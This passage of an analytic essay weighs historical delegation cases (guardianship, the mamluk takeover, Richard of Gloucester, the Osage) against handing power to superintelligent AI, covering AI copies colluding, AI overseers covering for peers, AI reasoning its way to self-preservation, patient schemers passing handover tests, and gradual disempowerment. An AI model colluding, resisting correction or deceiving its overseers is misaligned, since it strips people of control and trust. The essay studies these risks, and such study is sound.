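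The most obvious difference between superintelligent AI and the human cases is the size of the capability gap. Japan's engineering students and Minnesota's auditors could reach the level of the agents they replaced or checked, so their success is a poor guide to delegating to agents whose level no person can reach. Guardianship of people with advanced dementia doesn't show that such a gap is safe, because judges and auditors can check the guardians when the people themselves can't.

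Speed makes other safeguards less useful. Guardians typically file their accounts once a year, and the Merovingian kings had more than a century to notice what their mayors were doing. A system that worked a thousand times as fast as a person would do a thousand years of human work between annual accounts. Even a principal with the right to dismiss it might find out too late what it had done.

Human agents also have to learn separately, whereas copies of an AI model can learn different things and share what they learn. MIT Sloan quotes Hinton saying that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* explains that each copy calculates how its new data should change its internal connections, and then all the copies adopt the average change.

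Copying weakens the case for getting a second opinion, or for hiring rivals as Siam did, because ten copies of one AI model may all have the same flaw. But copying also helps principals, because testing one copy reveals something about the others, whereas Edward IV couldn't have learned about his brother Richard by testing another duke.

Copies of an AI system may also find it easier to work together than people do. Human conspirators distrust each other, often with good reason. The men who came to power in Egypt after the coup of 1250 spent the next decade murdering one another. Many dictators survive because their subjects can't tell who would join a revolt. AI systems that could read each other's plans, or that knew they had the same aims, might not have this problem. The long survival of unpopular rulers is therefore weak evidence that people could control a large population of AI systems.

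The most important difference may be that AI could eventually do without people. Nearly every agent in the record, including those who betrayed their rulers, needed other humans. Shoguns needed the emperor's authority, and the mamluks needed farmers to feed them. AI systems also need people for as long as people run the power stations and chip factories. If machines could do that work, we could learn little about the worst outcomes from cases in which a disloyal agent had to keep its subjects alive.

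### Why AI could be safer than human agents

Developers can shape an AI system's motives before giving it any power. Richard of Gloucester already had a claim to the throne and enemies on the royal council when he became protector, and nobody could have removed the motives these gave him. If training can produce an AI without such motives, past usurpers are a poor guide to how it will behave.

*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a half-joking essay, raises a serious objection to the hope that training will make AI loyal. Egypt's slave-soldiers, the mamluks, also went through years of training meant to make them loyal. In addition, a mamluk's sons couldn't follow him into the ranks, and his land went back to the state when he died. These rules were meant to keep any single family from building up power, but the mamluks seized power as a group. The essay concludes that agents who start out loyal may not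 stay loyal. It also compares the mamluks' later control over their own recruitment to an AI's ability to copy and adapt itself.

The essay exaggerates how well the training worked at first, since slave-soldiers had helped murder a caliph almost four centuries before the mamluks took power in Cairo. The masters also couldn't inspect a recruit's thoughts or train the same boy twice. The comparison of recruitment with AI training seems more useful, because if AI systems come to train their own successors, people who wanted to change the successors' motives might need the current systems' cooperation. Cairo also flourished under the mamluks, according to the essay, so the takeover wasn't necessarily terrible for the ruling family's subjects, though it was for the family itself.

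*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* raises a different doubt about training AI to care for people. In its account, an AI system would work out for itself that it needs to survive, whereas somebody else would have given it its care for people, so survival would win any conflict between the two. This doesn't follow, because a system that reasons its way to survival wants to survive for the sake of its other goals. If its main goal is looking after people, surviving at their expense would defeat the purpose. Parents didn't choose to love their children either, and some have died for them. The harder problem is making sure the training has really produced care for people.

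Being able to inspect AI systems might make them easier to oversee. Researchers can record every calculation inside a model, whereas a patient can't read a dentist's mind and Weber's officials could keep their files secret from the king. But researchers still understand only a small part of what the calculations mean. If they learn to recognize deception reliably, the studies of experts cheating uninformed clients will overstate the danger from AI.

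LeCun emphasizes that AI lacks an inherited drive for status. This mainly weakens the evidence from palace coups. It weakens the evidence from taxi drivers and estate agents less, because they can take a longer route or sell a house too soon without wanting power. Pressure to score well in training could produce similar behavior in AI.

AI systems could also check one another. A Colorado court's examiners lacked the time and knowledge to pursue one conservator's missing reports, but an AI examiner could have plenty of both, so the failures of human oversight may make the future look worse than it will be. But the AI checker needs to be honest as well as capable. If it is another copy of the system it is checking, or would gain by covering up for it, the principal is in much the same position as patients whose dentists agree to share the profits.

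### Whether the law would protect people nobody needed

Law and property rights keep most retired people fairly safe from younger neighbors who could easily rob them, and some people expect the same institutions to protect humanity from AI. Robin Hanson's 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values* argued that sharing laws with robots matters more than sharing values. AI systems would presumably need contracts and property rights to deal with each other. If they robbed humans, who would be the weakest owners, other owners might worry about being next.

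People could do very well under such an arrangement. Suppose AI makes the economy 100 times as large, while the share people own falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. They would be five times as rich as before, though they would have little say in how most of the economy was run.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the main reason to doubt that the protection would last. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system rebels or breaks the law. A government that got most of its money by taxing AI companies, for example, could more easily ignore its voters. People's losses of influence would also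 reinforce each other, because people with less economic power would find it harder to defend their political power.

The human record offers some support for this. The safety of retired people isn't a clear example of law protecting people whom nobody needs, because they can vote, they have children who work, and the workers who pay for their pensions also expect to grow old. Property rights are not secure when their owners have little influence over the people who enforce them. The Osage legally owned their oil rights, but another group wrote the laws, staffed the courts, and used guardianship to take their money.

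However, institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed one even though oil money made its government less dependent on ordinary taxpayers. Many countries that were autocracies when they found oil have remained autocracies. This gives some hope that rights that are secure before AI arrives would survive afterward. But Norway's judges, police and soldiers are still Norwegians, whereas in the gradual disempowerment argument, machines would do those jobs too.

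### Handing over on purpose

Some people think humanity should aim to hand decisions over to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay is a blogger's personal guest post for the research organization Forethought.

One blogger argues that AI could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster, and that a world with superintelligent AI will require making hard decisions quickly. Almost every past society did things that later ones found horrifying, so ours probably does too. The blogger therefore wants AI that thinks carefully about ethics and changes its mind for good reasons, rather than AI that preserves the values of the early twenty-first century forever.

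The essay sets demanding conditions for a handover: strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly scheming, stable preferences, a real talent for moral philosophy and a good record in lesser jobs, such as running a company. These tests are sensible, but a patient schemer could pass most of them, just as one might fool Cotra's young heir. The blogger suggests that researchers might learn to read the systems' motives directly, which would be harder to fake.

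The evidence needed to justify a handover to AI depends on how badly people would do on their own. The blogger guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1 percent of the possible value. On that estimate, even a 2 percent chance of the best future would be worth taking if a failed handover led to a future with no value. Someone who expects an unguided future to achieve half of the possible value would want better than even odds. Both would need better odds if a failed handover could produce something worse than nothing, such as enormous suffering.

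These guesses also assume that moral questions have correct answers, or at least reasonable compromises, for AI to find. Forethought's follow-up essay *Can AI do philosophy?* estimates about a 60 percent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to AI to electing representatives, but voters can remove their representatives at the next election. The essay's other comparison, with future generations, is closer. Every generation eventually hands over the world to its children, who change its values and can't be dismissed, and most people think this is better than forcing their own views on later generations forever. But children are born to human parents who spend years bringing them up, so a society has more reason to expect recognizably human values from its grandchildren than from AI.

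One proposed route is to give AI systems political rights, after which they could come to outnumber human voters. The blogger thinks this would be fair if the systems were conscious, and suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. A reader on Forethought's site objects that whoever controlled the systems' training could create millions of loyal voters and take over every institution at once. This objection seems serious. The blogger replies that such systems wouldn't be virtuous, so people shouldn't hand over control to them, but people would have to be able to recognize this before the handover.

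### Humans who serve ants

Even a perfectly loyal superintelligence might not be able to do what people want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer imagines that ants had got humans to serve them, with humans in the place of superintelligent AI. Serving the ants means doing what they would want by their own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for them. Conitzer tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans, each describing a different arrangement.

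| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Perform immediate tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and the humans have never studied medicine |
| Pursue satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
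| Give information, but never act | They can point out food, but can't explain infection |
| Act only in ways that ants can recognize | They lead infected ants away, but can't use an antifungal drug |
| Do anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants, which can never leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council argues endlessly about what that is |

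The fourth arrangement resembles Scientist AI, a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for systems that make predictions but do not act. Using such systems might be safer than letting AI act, but it would help only with problems that people could understand and deal with themselves.

In the last arrangement, the agency loss may have no definite size. If there is no fact about what ants would want from space travel, there is no loyal outcome to compare with the actual one. The net result of delegation can still be meaningful, because ants that get their bridges built are better off than ants with no humans at all, even if the humans could have done far more for them.

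Courts have faced a milder version of the problem of deciding for someone whose mind is very different from one's own. In 1976 judges in Massachusetts had to decide whether Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukemia and a mental age of under three, should have chemotherapy. The state's highest court said the aim was to choose what he would choose if he were competent, while taking into account that he wasn't and never would be. It approved withholding the treatment, partly because he couldn't have understood why people were making him suffer. The judges could at least draw on what pain and fear are like for any human being, but a superintelligence might share no such experience with people.

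Conitzer thinks the answer may depend on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and do the right thing without much guidance, though the right thing might not suit humans. If there aren't, people would have to supply the guidance, using concepts that might not fit the choices the AI faces.

The comparison with ants may be too pessimistic, because people, unlike ants, can ask what a fungus is, and they can learn and build instruments. Conitzer accepts that AI might be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could still follow the important decisions with enough time and help. He doubts it, citing quantum physics, which people still don't grasp well intuitively after a century of work. But engineers without that intuition have used the theory to build lasers and computer chips, so people may be able to check and use many ideas they can't fully picture.

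He also describes weaker systems that could still be dangerous. Some might be far ahead of people only in speed or engineering, and others might imitate people very well without understanding much. The human record is more relevant to these systems than to a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ant's. People could still judge much of what such a system did, as a king could judge whether his minister had won a war even if he couldn't have planned the war himself.
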